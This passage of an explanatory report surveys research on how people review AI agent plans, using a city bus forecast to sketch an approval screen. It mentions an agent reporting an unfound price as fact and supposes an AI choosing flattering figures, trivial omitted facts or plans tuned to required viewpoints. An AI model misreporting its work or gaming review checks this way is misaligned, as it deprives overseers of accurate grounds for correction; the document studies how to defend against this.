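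For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always one with the most extreme result in either direction. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses, including both extremes. They stated their beliefs before and after, and the researchers calculated:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. People who saw several analyses gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight (95% interval 0.15 to 0.41), and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also took 138 seconds longer on average and found the task harder, but two-thirds of them still preferred the display with several analyses. Nine analyses had slightly more effect than three, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

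The single analysis was a worst case, because an agent that usually picks a typical method would mislead people less. The questions also had no agreed answer, so "overreliance" here means moving too far towards an extreme. People's best guesses moved, but the range of answers they thought plausible hardly widened.

When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six proposed a specific alternative analysis. Showing the officer other possibilities is therefore better than telling the officer to imagine them. The bus software could run the forecast again with a snowy winter or a shortage of drivers. The city, not the AI system, should choose these alternatives.

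### Checklists and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the finished work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, users asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated a child's price it hadn't found, and only three users noticed.

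In the second study, participants judged answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants used each kind of summary on different tasks, so these figures are only a rough comparison. People who missed an error often said the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. They wanted a quick overview with details on request, including the agent's assumptions, its sources and anything it had searched for but not found.

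The researchers built many of these wishes into a new interface and compared it with the original. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, but the difference is too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole gain.

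People found errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. This may be partly because the interface displayed a green tick whenever the agent believed it had met a requirement, even when the agent was wrong. If the bus forecast comes with ticks, someone other than the AI system that wrote the plan should decide where they go.

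### Short summaries and detailed ones

In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) compared two ways of summarising evidence. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and chose between them when they felt ready. Some had an AI assistant that summarised their notes. Its "gist" summaries gave the main differences between the options, while its "verbatim" summaries kept the details.

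The order of the facts determined how hard it was to know when to stop. The most important ones came first, came late after some less useful ones, or were scattered at random. People chose better and felt more confident with the assistant than without it, especially when it was less certain where the important facts would appear. In the first experiment, detailed and gist summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy. Detailed summaries encouraged people to keep looking. When the key facts came late, 12 of the 15 people with detailed summaries read more than was worthwhile, though the difference from the gist group wasn't statistically significant.

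In that experiment, accuracy was high even without the assistant when the most important facts came first. Putting the largest gains and losses at the top of the bus forecast might help as much as rewriting it. However, the assistant only condensed what people had already noted and wasn't promoting a plan of its own.

### Deciding first and answering questions

Showing people more information about a plan helps only if they read it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs meant to stop people from accepting AI advice without thinking, for example by making them decide for themselves first or wait before they see the recommendation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these designs reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, more reliably than explanations do in single decisions. But in an experiment it cites, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence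 in psychiatric cases, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

People may also resent being slowed down. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people preferred less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. A vendor that chose its approval screen based on customer satisfaction would probably drop the more effective design.

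Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to AI plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before making their final judgment, some people had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, some had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and some had to do both. The rest only clicked "Proceed".

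The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions again did not match what worked. These plans were for essays and summaries and had no forecasts, but the question about assumptions would be easy to add to a bus plan. An officer asked to name one assumption behind the 36-minute journey might think of the number of drivers.

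The officer can't decide on a plan before seeing it, but they could write down a standard beforehand, such as a minimum saving of three minutes and no district without evening buses. This would make it harder for an attractive simulation to shift the standard, though none of these experiments tested this approach.

### A second adviser who argues the other side

Groups have long used a devil's advocate to find faults in a proposal. In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

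More recent experiments have used debates between advisers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about a story that they couldn't read in full. People were right 84% of the time when two experts who could read all of it argued for different answers, and 74% of the time when one expert argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half of the cases. The debates were about a third shorter than the conversations with one expert, so adding a second adviser doesn't necessarily take more of the person's time. Earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debates of only one or two turns.

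The debaters could quote the story to support their claims, but advisers who disagree about how many passengers will take the bus next year have no such text, so the officer might believe the more fluent one. An opposing adviser could also lower approval in general. In Lane and colleagues' field experiment, written reasons for rejection led screeners to turn down more good proposals as well as more bad ones.

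### Rules for pictures of proposed landscapes

Planning officials and residents often have to judge a proposed project from pictures of how it would look. In *Guidance for Crystal Ball Gazers* (2001), the landscape researcher Stephen Sheppard proposed a code of ethics under which people who make such pictures would show typical or important views, disclose their assumptions and the likely error, and avoid sales techniques.

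Scottish Natural Heritage's 2017 guidance, *Visual Representation of Wind Farms*, is more specific. It prescribes the camera, lens and tripod height, and calls for developers to agree viewpoints with the planning authority. Developers also record each position, so anyone can stand in the same place and compare the picture with the view. This makes it harder for developers to choose the viewpoint from which the turbines look smallest.

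A city could apply the same rules to the bus simulation. It could require a view of the hospital stop on a wet Monday morning in November and another of the eastern suburbs at 9:30 at night. The vendor would have to state which details came from the traffic model and which came from an image generator. The city could also choose a few extra viewpoints at random after the AI system has finished its plan, which would make it harder to design a plan that looks good only from the required ones.

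Neither document shows that its rules lead officials to approve better projects. Even carefully made pictures can differ from what gets built, so the rules can only limit how misleading a picture is.

### An approval screen for the bus plan

The table sketches a screen that combines these ideas. The records of earlier plans, the extra forecasts and the eastern suburbs' last bus are invented. "Tested" means one of the experiments above varied the element on a screen for reviewing an AI agent's work, though often together with other changes. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from other kinds of judgment. "Untested" means none of these experiments isolated the element, although others may have.

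| Element | What the officer sees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The city's own conditions, word for word | "No district may lose its evening service" | Tested, with other changes |
| Fixed fields | Average journey 41 to 36 minutes (range 33 to 40); costs down 2%; 18,000 residents over 500 metres further from a stop | Adding facts: tested. Fixing the fields in advance: untested |
| Base rate | The system's last 20 bus plans delivered 60% of the forecast saving on average | Tested elsewhere |
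| Other assumptions | 34 minutes in a mild winter, 38 in a snowy one, 42 with too few drivers | Tested |
| Benefits and harms with equal richness | One scene of Amina's ride and one of a resident's longer walk, equal in length and style, each with the number of people affected | Untested |
| Strongest omitted fact | The last bus to the eastern suburbs leaves at 7 p.m. | Untested; a reminder about missing facts: tested elsewhere |
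| Detail on request | Each figure opens the map or simulation run behind it | Tested, with other changes |
| One question before the decision | "Name one assumption behind the journey time" | Tested |

If earlier plans delivered 60% of their predicted saving, the officer should use that base rate and expect this plan to save about 3 minutes instead of 5, which gives an average journey of 38 minutes. The evidence that base rates help comes from forecasting tournaments, in which about an hour of training improved people's predictions by 6% to 11%. That training covered other methods besides looking for comparable past cases. The record of past bus plans would also include only those the city approved.

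Fixed fields limit selective truth because the AI system can no longer choose which figures to show. In this example, the city's conditions and the omitted fact matter most to the officer's decision. The figures in the fixed fields are all accurate, and an officer who saw only those might approve the plan. An officer who also sees the condition and the 7 p.m. bus on the same screen can easily tell that the plan breaks a rule and send it back.

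The AI system that wrote the forecast shouldn't choose the omitted fact, because it could pick a trivial one. A separate reviewer with access to the full simulation results could choose the fact most likely to change the decision. But almost any forecast will omit some unwelcome fact, so this field might make officers too reluctant to approve good plans.

Equal richness is also hard to achieve. One scene for each side gives the losers half the attention, although they are only 6% of residents. Showing ten residents at random would be more representative, but would have a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of including none of the 18,000 losers. The screen therefore shows one scene for each side with the numbers next to them, though an officer might still pay more attention to the scenes.

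Reading the whole screen would take much longer than reading three figures. That is reasonable for a plan that will affect a city for years, but a coding agent that asks for approval dozens of times a day would need to show something shorter or ask less often.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not specify what the interface should look like. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

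A rich simulation and a sparse summary could both meet these requirements. Article 14 doesn't require providers to measure whether overseers can tell good output from bad. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and so neglects the design and context that cause overreliance. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says that a law can guarantee that overseers have the power to intervene, but not that they know when to use it. It recommends that people regularly practise the work without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

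Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

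The rule may not cover a bus planner. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are safety components, but under the 2026 regulation, that term excludes systems meant only to improve performance or the efficiency of a service. In that case, a city that wanted the protections of Article 14 for its bus plan would have to write them into its contract with the vendor.
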